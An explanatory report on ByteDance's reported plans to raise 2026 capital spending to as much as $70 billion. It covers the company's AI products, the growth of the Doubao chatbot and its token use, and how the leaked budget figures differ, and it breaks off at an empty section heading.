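# ByteDance's AI spending and its bid to lead in China and challenge Amazon and Microsoft

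## ByteDance, its AI businesses and what a capital spending figure counts

ByteDance is the Beijing company behind the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. In May 2026 it was discussing capital spending of as much as $70 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 total, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). It aimed to lead the AI market in China and challenge the top US companies abroad. The figure came from anonymous sources, not from ByteDance.

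### The company

Zhang Yiming and his friend Liang Rubo started ByteDance in 2012 in a rented Beijing apartment. Their first big product was Toutiao, a news app that used software rather than an editor to choose what each reader saw. The company then used the same method for short videos, launching Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok in other countries in 2017. Gordon (2025), in *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*, put TikTok's audience at over 1.5 billion people a month. ByteDance also owns the video editor CapCut, the lifestyle app Lemon8 and the office software Lark. Liang has been chief executive since Zhang stepped down in 2021, according to Contrary Research's company profile, and Zhang remains an important shareholder.

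Most of the money comes from advertising and shopping. Advertisers pay for slots between the videos in a user's feed. Creators show products, often in live broadcasts, and the platform takes a commission when viewers buy them in the app. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, describes this as a model ByteDance perfected in China before taking it abroad.

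Media reports put ByteDance's revenue at $155 billion in 2024, with almost $40 billion of it from outside China. Sacra's *ByteDance* gives an outside estimate of $186 billion for 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue reportedly rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) gives the total for that half as $120 billion. Most of the revenue still comes from Douyin. The foreign share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to more than 30% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), a Chinese-language account of The Information's report.

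ByteDance is private and files no 10-K, the annual report that US regulators require of listed companies (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). One of its investors sees being private as an advantage because managers can spend heavily for the long term without answering to stock market investors. But Gordon notes that ByteDance cannot raise money from public shareholders, as its rivals Alibaba and Tencent can.

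A 2024 US law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, on the ground that Chinese ownership threatened national security. On 22 January 2026, ByteDance closed a deal with a group of mostly American investors to form a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which took charge of US users' data, content moderation and the security of the algorithm that picks the videos. ByteDance retains 19.9% of the new company, according to the founding statement from the private equity firm Silver Lake, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX hold 15% each.

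The price was strangely low. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) cites a source who confirmed a valuation of around $14 billion, which is about what analysts think TikTok earns from US advertising in a year. Gordon suggests the venture was cheap because it does so little. E-commerce, advertising and marketing stay with TikTok's other US entities, which ByteDance owns outright, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. The venture also licenses the algorithm from ByteDance, for a fee that could reportedly reach half of its US profits.

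Contrary Research is gloomier, writing that the deal leaves ByteDance with "minority economics". The founding statement fits Gordon's reading better because it assigns the activities that bring in money to TikTok's global company. But it doesn't specify how revenue or profit is split, so the cost of the deal to ByteDance is still uncertain.

### The AI products and how to measure their use

ByteDance sells or gives away its AI under several names:

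- Doubao is its chatbot for China, which it launched in August 2023, and also the name of the family of models behind the chatbot.
- Seed is the label on models from its research team, among them Seed-OSS-36B, which outside developers can download and adapt.
- Seedance generates video, and Everlyn and colleagues rated it the best model of its kind in September 2026.
- Volcano Engine is its cloud business, which sells computing and access to AI models to companies in China.
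- BytePlus is the brand for cloud and AI services outside China.

Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing and AI models to other businesses, so BytePlus is the part of ByteDance that competes with them most directly abroad.

The usual measure of a chatbot's popularity is its monthly active users, the number of people (strictly, devices) that open the app at least once in a month. Daily active users are those that open it on a given day. Someone who asks Doubao one question in March counts the same in the monthly figure as someone who talks to it every hour. Everlyn and colleagues put Doubao's monthly active users at 345 million.

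Tokens instead measure the amount of work the models do. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and a company's daily count includes both what its models take in and what they put out. ByteDance's models handled more than 30 trillion tokens a day in September 2025, according to one of its executives. Business customers of its basic model were then paying 2.6 yuan, or 37 cents, per million tokens, Gordon reports. If customers paid that price for every token, 30 trillion would bring in about $11 million a day. But ByteDance earns no such fee on the tokens its own apps use, so a token count is a poor guide to revenue.

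Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is running that model to answer users. A developer can stop training when the model is good enough, but inference continues for as long as people use the product, and its cost rises with every question. A company with a popular chatbot therefore needs more chips even if it never trains another model.

### Buying and renting

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, such as chips, servers and data centres. An operating expense is a running cost, such as wages, electricity or rent. A company deducts an operating expense from profit in full in the year it arises, but spreads the cost of a capital purchase over the years it expects to use it. Each year's share of that cost is called depreciation.

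Suppose one company buys servers for $1 billion and expects them to last five years, after which they are worth nothing. It pays the whole sum at once and reports $1 billion of capex, but its profit falls by $200 million in each of the five years. A second company rents identical servers for five years at $250 million a year, an invented price that leaves the owner some return.

| | Buying | Renting |
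|---|---|---|
| Capex in the first year | $1 billion | $0 |
| Capex in the next four years | $0 | $0 |
| Charge against profit, each year | $200 million (depreciation) | $250 million (rent) |
| Cash paid in the first year | $1 billion | $250 million |
| Cash paid over five years | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |

Both companies run the same machines, and the renter eventually pays more for them, but it would appear to have no servers if the two were compared on capital spending.

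Because of depreciation, a year of heavy buying also reduces profit in later years. If ByteDance spent the full $70 billion on equipment with a five-year life, the depreciation charge would be $14 billion a year, and purchases in later years would add to it. The actual charge would probably be somewhat lower, since part of the money would go into buildings, which last longer than servers.

Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of the data centre capacity that developers have delivered in China. ByteDance rents nearly all of this capacity from colocation companies, which typically provide the building, power and cooling while the tenant brings its own servers. Under this arrangement, ByteDance's capex includes its chips but not the buildings that house them.

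The capital spending figure can also leave out chips that ByteDance uses abroad. ByteDance spends billions of dollars leasing overseas data centres, where it can legally use Nvidia's most advanced processors, and companies typically record such leases as operating expenses, according to Zhang and Xing in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. Bangura reported in November 2026, in *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers*, that ByteDance was close to another large contract. If ByteDance rents those servers, the $500 million will not count towards its capital spending.

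Real accounts are less clear-cut than the table. Accounting rules treat many long leases as assets of the tenant, and some companies include some of their leases in the capex they announce. ByteDance does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell which of its leases, if any, are in the $70 billion. A comparison with a company that owns more of its data centres probably understates ByteDance's computing power, but the amount is unknown.

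### How far to trust a leaked budget

Nearly every figure about ByteDance's finances comes from unnamed people or outside estimates, and the figures often disagree, most sharply on profit for 2025. Jiemian's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* reports a fall of over 70%, but people who spoke to Bloomberg put profit at roughly $50 billion, which would be a large rise from the $33 billion reported for 2024. A ByteDance executive responded on the record to the reported fall in The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, saying that revenue and profit had both grown, excluding changes in preferred stock and the cost of share options.

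Such items can be enormous without affecting the company's operations. When a private company's valuation rises, it may have to record the increase in the value of investors' preferred shares as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. So both profit figures may be accurate and differ only in which items they include.

Other mismatches are harder to explain. The Standard reports that foreign revenue grew by nearly 50% in 2025 and domestic revenue by 20%. Since a quarter of revenue came from abroad the year before, total revenue would have grown by about 27%, but Sacra estimates roughly 20%. Gordon cites a Chinese business outlet's figure of around 3.5 trillion yuan for the value of goods sold through Douyin, while Contrary Research gives 490 billion yuan for 2024, a seventh as much.

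Spending plans pose a further difficulty because three things get reported as "the budget". The ceiling is the most that managers are discussing, the approved budget is the sum they have agreed to, and the outturn is what the company has spent by the end of the year. Managers may approve far less than the ceiling. They may then underspend because chips arrive late or a government blocks their sale, or overspend because prices rise.

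The $70 billion is a ceiling for an increase that Bloomberg wrote ByteDance was "considering." Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* gives the range under discussion as 400 to 500 billion yuan, or $59 to $74 billion, although its title presents the increase as decided. Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft* notes that the amounts were preliminary and open to review every quarter. Less than three weeks before Bloomberg's report, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) had reported a much smaller change. The two reports need not conflict, since Feng's sources described a rise in the budget and Bloomberg's described how high it might go.

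An earlier figure had also been presented as more certain when it was repeated. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. Shah (2025), in the Reuters report *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, called the plans preliminary and said Reuters could not immediately verify them. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) said the company "has revealed plans", though ByteDance had not responded to a request for comment.

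In early 2025, two people briefed on the matter said ByteDance had earmarked over 150 billion yuan for capital spending that year, about half of it for use abroad, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans 150 billion yuan capex in 2025 mostly on AI*. Gordon records that ByteDance called a Reuters report of a budget that size "incorrect". In December, the Financial Times's sources put actual spending for the year at about 150 billion yuan, or $21 billion, while Asia Tech Review's summary of the Bloomberg report puts it at around $25 billion.

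The leaked budget was close to the leaked figures for actual spending, despite the denial. This is some reason to take leaks of ByteDance's budgets seriously, although the spending figures are also leaks and no audited number exists. The two spending figures may differ by $4 billion because the lower one covers AI infrastructure and the higher one appears to cover all capital spending.

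## August 2023 to March 2026: how Doubao reached 345 million monthly users

Doubao's audience is easier to check than ByteDance's budgets because outside research firms track how many people use each app. According to these firms, Doubao was ahead of other Chinese chatbots by 2024, lost the lead for part of 2025, and more than doubled its users between August 2025 and March 2026.

### From launch to the lead

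ByteDance began testing Doubao internally in June 2023 and released it two months later, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. The search company Baidu had made the fastest start in China with its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. The startup Moonshot AI launched another rival, Kimi, in October 2023, and Tencent followed with Yuanbao in May 2024.

By the spring of 2024, Doubao had passed Ernie in iPhone downloads. The data firm Sensor Tower, cited in Fortune (2024), counted almost 9 million downloads of Doubao in the year to April, against 8 million for Ernie. It put Doubao's monthly users at only a little over 4 million, but its figures left out Android phones. Later in 2024, the tracker Aicpb put Doubao at 51 million monthly users in China, about four times Ernie's number (Jiang, *China’s hottest AI bot*).

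In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese lab, released a model that matched ChatGPT's abilities at far lower cost, and its chatbot became a serious competitor. Alibaba also turned Quark, a search and cloud storage app, into an AI assistant. In March 2025 Quark led the Chinese AI apps with nearly 150 million monthly users worldwide, according to Jiang in *Alibaba’s Quark surpasses ByteDance’s Doubao, DeepSeek as China’s top AI app*. Many of them had presumably been using Quark before it became an AI app.

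Sources differ on when Doubao overtook DeepSeek. Jiang's ranking already had Doubao ahead in March. In August 2025, Doubao had 157 million monthly users, up 6.6% from July, and DeepSeek had 143 million, down 4%, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile that Chow reported in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. Chow writes that Doubao "remains" the most popular app, but the monthly changes imply about 147 million users for Doubao and 149 million for DeepSeek in July, so on QuestMobile's count Doubao probably moved ahead only in August. QuestMobile also found that almost 40% of the people who left DeepSeek's chatbot in May switched to Doubao.

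By December 2025 Doubao had 227 million monthly users, according to Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026), and over 100 million people had used it in a single day.

### Where the 345 million comes from

QuestMobile published its March figure of 345 million monthly users on 21 April 2026, in its first-quarter data, according to Sina's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). Everlyn and colleagues gave the same number in September, so theirs was probably the March count, by then half a year old.

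This is an outside estimate, not a disclosure by ByteDance. Such trackers typically observe a sample of phones and scale up. QuestMobile's ranking covers "AI-native" apps (those built around AI), so it appears to leave out people who use the same models inside Douyin. It may also undercount AI users at Baidu and Tencent, who can find AI in Baidu's search engine or Tencent's messaging app WeChat without opening a separate chatbot.

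Sina reports that Alibaba's Qwen had 166 million monthly users in March and DeepSeek had 127 million. Two other sources are broadly consistent with these figures. Zhu (2026) analyzes app data from January to March in *China's AI app market* and finds that Doubao had roughly twice as many users as the second-largest app. Caixin's *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao* (2026) also gives 345 million for Doubao and ranks the apps in the same order, with Yuanbao fourth. That puts Yuanbao below 127 million and Ernie lower still.

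Daily figures add detail for those two. *Monthly App Tracker* (Shi and Guo, 2026), a report from the bank Nomura, uses QuestMobile's daily user numbers for February. Sina reports the levels at which three of the apps settled after the holiday.

| Millions of users | Monthly, March 2026 | Daily, February 2026 | Daily, after the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 345 | 95.8 | about 140 |
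| Qwen (Alibaba) | 166 | 38 | about 30 |
| DeepSeek | 127 | no figure | no figure |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | below 127 | 17.2 | about 9 |
| Ernie (Baidu) | below Yuanbao | 0.69 | no figure |

Doubao had more monthly users than Qwen and DeepSeek combined, though the same person can be counted in all three rows. Its lead in daily use was wider. About 40% of Doubao's monthly users opened it on a typical day after the holiday, compared with about 18% of Qwen's.

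Aicpb's monthly count is close to QuestMobile's. Hong reports that Aicpb counted 330 million Doubao users in May 2026, after a small fall that followed news of paid plans. The two firms' daily counts differ much more. *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* reports that, by Aicpb's count, Doubao passed 100 million daily users on 16 February, about four times its level early that month. That implies roughly 25 million before the holiday, while QuestMobile's figures imply about 75 million in January. The ranking of the apps is therefore much more reliable than any single daily count.

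### What drove the doubling

Doubao gained 188 million monthly users between August 2025 and March 2026. It added about 70 million by December, or 17 to 18 million a month, before any holiday campaign, and the other 118 million in the next three months. Sina reports a gain of 101 million for the first quarter, perhaps because the December figure comes from a slightly different count. By either count, more than half of the growth came in the quarter that included the Lunar New Year.

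Chinese technology companies use the Spring Festival holiday to sign up users, and in 2026 they promoted chatbots. ByteDance paid 1 billion yuan to be the exclusive AI partner of the Spring Festival Gala, the country's most-watched television broadcast, according to Caixin. Doubao appeared on screen repeatedly on the night of 16 February and gave viewers traditional red envelopes of money. The app recorded 1.9 billion interactions, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 4.5 billion yuan on subsidies for their own apps.

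Qwen gained the most from the season, adding 126 million monthly users in the first quarter compared with about 100 million for Doubao, though Qwen started from a much smaller base. Together they added far more than the 130 million new users QuestMobile counted for the whole industry, which makes sense if many people collected gifts from several apps.

Over 73.5 million people used Qwen on 7 February, according to Ruwitch (2026), but its daily use later settled at less than half of that. Ruwitch spoke to a delivery driver, Li Hao, who took a free milk tea from Qwen and then went back to Doubao. Doubao passed 144 million daily users after the gala, and Sina reports that it held at around 140 million. That seems a little high compared with the 95.8 million for February as a whole, although the February figure includes two weeks before the gala.

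Zhu credits the promotions with much of Doubao's position in March. They clearly helped, but the monthly count for March includes only people who opened the app after the holiday, so it reflects more than one night's television audience. If Doubao had kept growing at its autumn pace, it would have reached about 280 million monthly users by March. By this rough estimate, the gala and anything else new that quarter account for the other 65 million or so.

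### Distribution or a better model?

Wei Sun, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, thinks ByteDance won because it was better at reaching people. The firm's *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China* argues that "the best technology doesn't always win; the best distribution does." ByteDance could send users from Douyin to Doubao at a lower cost because it owned the app, while rivals had to buy advertising to reach the same viewers. An insider told the news site 36Kr that Doubao had needed less marketing money than any other ByteDance product that reached 100 million daily users. This is partly because the value of promoting Doubao on Douyin need not appear in a marketing budget.

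The standing of ByteDance's models partly supports Sun's view. Gordon writes that in late 2025, people who followed Chinese AI usually considered the most powerful language model to be one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or a startup such as Moonshot AI. If skill with text had decided which chatbot people used, Doubao should not have been gaining users while DeepSeek lost them. In April 2026, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, ranked the newer Doubao 2.0 models among the world's best, though his company sells them.

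Tencent's results don't fit this theory well. WeChat has over a billion monthly users, according to Fortune (2026), so no company in China was better placed to promote a chatbot. Tencent had also spent nearly 6 billion yuan advertising its chatbot, Yuanbao, by July 2025, KrASIA reports. Yet Yuanbao ranked fourth in March 2026, and its daily users had dropped to about 9 million. Baidu's New Year campaign added only about 100,000 daily users to Ernie. DeepSeek took little part in the promotions but still had 127 million monthly users, presumably because people thought its model was good.

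So access to a large audience was not enough, and the app's features probably explain much of the difference. Doubao understands spoken dialects, and in May 2025 ByteDance added real-time video calls with the chatbot. Its image tools were simple enough to spread through social media. One, a photo feature that arranges three frames as a collage, drove millions of downloads a day. Li Bangzhu, who founded Aicpb, told Chow that ByteDance's developers keep asking which practical problems they need to solve, "rather than merely piling up model capabilities".

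By 2026, being free no longer set Doubao apart. Baidu had tried charging for Ernie but made it completely free in April 2025.

Model quality was also part of the appeal, though not the kind that rankings of text models measure. Gordon quotes the analyst Grace Shao, who sees ByteDance's strength in "their image and visual stuff". In January 2026, JPMorgan took Doubao's 100 million daily users as a sign that general chat had become "good enough" for the mass market, and that companies with large platforms could now make it a habit. This helps reconcile the two views, because once several models are good enough, better reasoning attracts few ordinary users, and reach and convenience matter more. Sun's slogan is too strong, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that ByteDance simply had the best chatbot.

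### From users to computing demand

ByteDance's computing load grew faster than its audience. Its models processed 12.7 trillion tokens a day in March 2025 and more than 30 trillion in September. According to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026), the figure was over 120 trillion by March 2026, double the level three months earlier and about 1,000 times the level in May 2024, when ByteDance launched the Doubao models for businesses.

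| Month | Tokens per day | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 0.12 trillion | |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | 59% |
| September 2025 | 30 trillion | 15% |
| March 2026 | 120 trillion | 26% |

Growth was bound to slow after the first year because it had started from a tiny base. Its later acceleration is more surprising. Use doubles about every five months at 15% monthly growth and every three months at 26%.

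The doubling in three months implies about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of December. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which reported on 25 March that daily use had passed 100 trillion after rising over 60% in less than two months. That implies a little over 60 trillion in late January. If both reports count the same traffic, nearly all of the increase came in February and March. ByteDance's release of its video model Seedance 2.0 on 12 February may have contributed.

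Chatbot conversations cannot account for most of the 120 trillion daily tokens. Spread across 345 million monthly users, that total is about 350,000 tokens per person per day, roughly the length of three novels, and the average user opened Doubao less than twice a day. Tan Dai attributed the recent growth to video creation and to agents, programs that call the model at each step of a multi-step task. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, considers video the main driver, since a single clip can take tens of millions of tokens. At 20 million tokens each, 6 million clips a day would account for all 120 trillion.

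Business customers also contribute to usage. Volcano Engine handled 49.2% of the tokens in China's cloud market in the first half of 2025, according to the research firm IDC, cited in KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025). By March 2026, 140 companies had each used more than a trillion tokens on Volcano Engine since joining, up from 100 at the end of 2025.

Yang also compares ByteDance's 120 trillion tokens a day with the 140 trillion that a Chinese government agency reported for the whole country in March. This would leave only 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else, which is hard to believe when Qwen alone had 166 million users. Some of ByteDance's tokens come from abroad, and the agency and the company may count differently.

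ByteDance's models processed 63.3 billion tokens in the busiest minute of the New Year gala campaign. Within weeks, they were processing 120 trillion a day, an average of 83 billion a minute. If the two figures cover the same services, average use had passed the holiday peak.

Processing four times as many tokens does not necessarily take four times as many chips, because some models use far less computation per token than others and engineers keep finding savings. In October 2025 Volcano Engine let customers choose how long its Doubao 1.6 model reasons before it answers. According to the company's announcement, reproduced by datayuan in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, the low setting cut output tokens by 77.5% with no loss of quality. Token use still quadrupled in the six months to March 2026, and some people inside ByteDance were already warning that the cost of inference for so many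 users could reduce its margins.

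## December 2025 to May 2026: how the 2026 budget grew from 160 billion yuan to as much as $70 billion

ByteDance drew up its first known 2026 budget before its token use doubled early that year. In late December 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported preliminary plans for 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) of capital spending. Two more reports followed in May 2026, and the second put the possible total at roughly three times the December figure.

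### December 2025: 160 billion yuan

The December plan was cautious. The newspaper's sources put 2025 spending at about 150 billion yuan, so ByteDance was proposing an increase of less than 7%. Yet its models were already processing about twice as many tokens a day as in September.

More than half of the money, 85 billion yuan, was for AI processors, the chips that train and run models. It was unclear how many ByteDance could buy from Nvidia. The US had recently relaxed its rules on exporting the H200, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation, but China's government had not yet let companies import it. According to Zhang and Xing, ByteDance planned a trial order of 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each. The order would cost $400 million, roughly 3% of the processor budget, so the plan hardly depended on it. The sources added that capital spending could rise significantly if ByteDance could buy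 H200s without restriction.

SiliconANGLE reported that ByteDance would lease more data centres abroad as a fallback. These leases would add computing power but probably not count towards the capital budget.

Accounts of the report disagree about what the 160 billion yuan covers. Reuters' *ByteDance plans to spend $23b towards AI infrastructure in 2026* describes it as capital expenditure on AI infrastructure. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025) describes it as ByteDance's total capital spending, most of it for AI infrastructure. On Pandaily's reading, the sum would also have to cover anything else the company builds or buys for long-term use, such as offices.

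### 9 May 2026: more than 200 billion yuan

Two people told Feng, of the South China Morning Post, that ByteDance had raised its planned capital spending for the year to more than 200 billion yuan, at least 25% above the 160 billion yuan discussed in December. They too called the December plan preliminary, so ByteDance may never have approved the lower figure.

One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. AI servers need a lot of memory, including high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly. Some of the extra 40 billion yuan would therefore cover higher memory prices rather than buy more computing power, though the source did not say how much.

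ByteDance had also set aside a larger share of the budget for Chinese chips, to reduce its geopolitical risk and heed Beijing's call to use them. The budget had grown by at least a quarter even though Beijing had still not approved imports of the H200, which might have pushed it up, according to the Financial Times's sources.

Feng put the new budget at more than 200 billion yuan. Zhang (2026), in *ByteDance (字节跳动) Raises 2026 AI Infrastructure Budget to 200 Billion RMB*, soon dropped "more than" and gave it as 200 billion yuan. This omission makes the next report look more contradictory than it was.

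### 27 May 2026: as much as $70 billion

Eighteen days after Feng's report, Bloomberg put the sum under discussion at as much as $70 billion. Asia Tech Review and a Chinese summary from the same day, listed on DoNews' *字节跳动* page, both give the range as 400 to 500 billion yuan. The bottom of this range was twice the minimum Feng had reported. The top comes to about $74 billion, so $70 billion was a round number and not a strict limit.

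The amounts were open to quarterly review, so managers could still raise or cut the total later in the year, but they would have only a few months to spend any increase.

They had also discussed raising capital spending to $100 billion in 2027. According to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), a Chinese account of a later Bloomberg report, this would depend on the economy and the business environment staying favourable. Spending $100 billion would be 43% above the ceiling for 2026 and four times the $25 billion ByteDance reportedly spent in 2025. If spending in 2026 ends up well below the ceiling, reaching $100 billion would require a much larger increase.

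The Financial Times and South China Morning Post figures are in yuan, while Bloomberg's two best-known figures are in dollars. The table converts the December figures at 7.04 yuan to the dollar, the rate Reuters used then. It converts the May figures at 6.80, the rate implied by a conversion in IT之家's *公司历来规模最大：消息称字节跳动寻求200亿美元海外贷款* (2026), from late June. That rate also gives the dollar amounts most outlets printed in May.

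| Report | What the figure describes | Billion yuan | Billion dollars | Yuan per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, December 2025 | Spending in 2025 | about 150 | 21.3 | 7.04 |
| Financial Times, December 2025 | Preliminary plan for 2026 | 160 | 22.7 | 7.04 |
| Financial Times, December 2025 | Part of that plan for AI processors | 85 | 12.1 | 7.04 |
| South China Morning Post, 9 May 2026 | Planned spending for 2026 | over 200 | over 29.4 | 6.80 |
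| Bloomberg, 27 May 2026 | Bottom of the range for 2026 | 400 | 58.8 | 6.80 |
| Bloomberg, 27 May 2026 | Headline maximum for 2026 | 476 | 70 | 6.80 |
| Bloomberg, 27 May 2026 | Top of the range for 2026 | 500 | 73.5 | 6.80 |
| Bloomberg, 27 May 2026 | Sum discussed for 2027 | 680 | 100 | 6.80 |

Exchange rates account for very little of the growth. At the May rate, the original 160 billion yuan would have been worth $23.5 billion, up less than $1 billion from December.

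### Whose goals are they?

Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance hoped the extra spending would help it "lead the Chinese AI market and challenge the top US players abroad." Bloomberg attributed the amounts to people familiar with the matter but gave no source for these goals, and ByteDance has not announced them as the purpose of the budget. They are therefore best read as Bloomberg's description of what the company is trying to do.

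The free opening of the report mentions neither Amazon nor Microsoft. Accounts of the rest mention them only alongside Alphabet and Meta, as the four companies that together plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026. Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI* and 鞭牛士's August article both group them this way. The Rallies article has Microsoft in its title, but its text makes the same spending comparison.

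"Challenge Amazon and Microsoft" is a reasonable interpretation of "top US players", since BytePlus competes with both companies. But the phrase could just as well refer to the companies with the best models. Zhang names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as ByteDance's main competitors.

In the autumn, ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming also told the company's AI staff that it could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI but would not reach their level until at least 2029 or 2030, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report of 11 November. This is the closest thing to a statement from inside ByteDance of its goal abroad, but it too is a leak, and it concerns model quality, not cloud computing sales.

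Zhang Yiming also told the staff that ByteDance trained its Seed language models on several orders of magnitude less data than the leading US companies use. That is a gap of at least a hundredfold, which a bigger server budget would not directly close.

### Why the figure doubled in 18 days

The reports may have counted different things. The Financial Times and the South China Morning Post wrote mainly about AI infrastructure, while Bloomberg wrote about all capital spending. The two leaked figures for 2025 spending, about $21 billion and $25 billion, may differ for the same reason. If so, the wider measure is about 17% larger. Adding 17% to Feng's $29.4 billion gives $34.5 billion, still $24 billion short of the bottom of Bloomberg's range.

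Foreign projects could add more. The Decoder's *bytedance plans over 30 billion for ai expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland alongside Feng's figure. If Feng's sources left both out and Bloomberg's counted them in full, the total would reach about $61 billion, just inside the range. But that would require ByteDance to pay for the entire Thai project in one year, and companies normally spread projects of that size over several. ByteDance's 2025 budget also included foreign spending, according to The Edge Malaysia's *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$20b capex in 2025, mostly on AI* (2025), so Feng's figure may already include the foreign projects.

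Different sources may also know about different budgets, as happened in January 2025. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend $12 billion on AI infrastructure, and two days later Reuters reported a plan for over 150 billion yuan ($20.6 billion) in total capital spending. The second figure was about 70% higher, and ByteDance is unlikely to have changed its plans that much in two days. The larger sum proved closer to what the company reportedly spent that year, but one case isn't enough to conclude that the larger leak is usually right.

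The sources in May 2026 were probably also describing different stages of a decision, with one report giving a minimum and the other a maximum. Both headlines would have been accurate if ByteDance eventually spent 300 billion yuan ($44 billion). But the range starts at 400 billion yuan, which is harder to reconcile with Feng's report. Some people at ByteDance were evidently discussing at least twice the minimum that others had just described as the plan.

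There were good reasons for a real increase in the budget. Daily token use had doubled between December and March, and managers may not have allowed for this when they drew up the first plan. ByteDance also later sought a very large loan, which banks had increased to $29.6 billion by September. It had made roughly $50 billion of profit in 2025, so it might not have needed to borrow that much for a budget of 200 billion yuan. However, the loan is for general corporate purposes, so it doesn't prove that managers approved the larger budget.

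An outside forecast suggests a total in between. In June, Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to spend about $100 billion combined in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI大战*. Alibaba and Tencent had spent about $31 billion the year before, according to Asia Tech Review. ByteDance could come close to $70 billion within Goldman's total only if its rivals barely increased their spending. If ByteDance spent just $30 billion, the other three would have to spend $70 billion, which would probably mean doubling their spending. Goldman may have made the forecast before Bloomberg's report, so it is weak evidence of what ByteDance's managers later decided.

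Reaching the $70 billion ceiling would also have been hard so late in the year. If ByteDance had spent evenly from January to May at a rate of 200 billion yuan a year, it would have used about 83 billion yuan by the end of May, leaving 393 billion to spend in seven months. Monthly spending would have had to rise from 17 billion yuan to 56 billion. Real spending is less even, since a single large delivery of chips can make up much of a quarter's total. But a company would need to have already placed many of its orders to more than triple its pace within weeks.

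Most likely, ByteDance had a working budget of somewhat over 200 billion yuan in early May, and its managers were considering a much larger one by the end of the month. The difference in scope probably accounts for a few billion dollars, and higher memory prices may have raised both figures.

### Errors in circulation

*ByteDance Weighs Up to $89 Billion AI Investment* (2026), an apparently machine-written page on an unrelated website, gives Bloomberg's maximum of US$70 billion as US$89 billion because it confuses US and Singapore dollars. 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) converts ByteDance's US$29.6 billion loan to S$37.6 billion, a rate of 1.27. At that rate, US$70 billion is S$89 billion. The page's producer probably copied a Singapore outlet's conversion and changed the currency but not the number.

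Bloomberg gave the $70 billion figure for "this year", but Simonetta mistakenly spreads it over 2026 and 2027. The resulting $35 billion a year would almost remove the conflict with Feng's report of "more than" $29.4 billion, but it would not be more than double the 2025 total of around $25 billion. The separate discussion of $100 billion for 2027 may have caused the error.

*ByteDance Considers Up to $70 Billion in AI Infrastructure Spending for 2025* wrongly places the spending in 2025, the year of the profit that was to fund much of it. It is an aggregator's summary that carries the name of Bloomberg's reporter, Haze Fan. The sentences it quotes from the original do not contain the mistake.

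The most common error is to present a discussion as a decision. Asia Tech Review wrote that ByteDance had "committed to" doubling its capital spending to more than $70 billion, when $70 billion was the most it was considering and it had not committed to that amount. The error can be much subtler. 龙 writes in the body of *报道：字节跳动获得近300亿美元贷款 规模为亚洲今年以来第二大* that ByteDance is considering up to $70 billion, but the summary at the top calls it a plan. A reader who saw only the summary would think that the budget was closer to approval.

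### What has emerged since May

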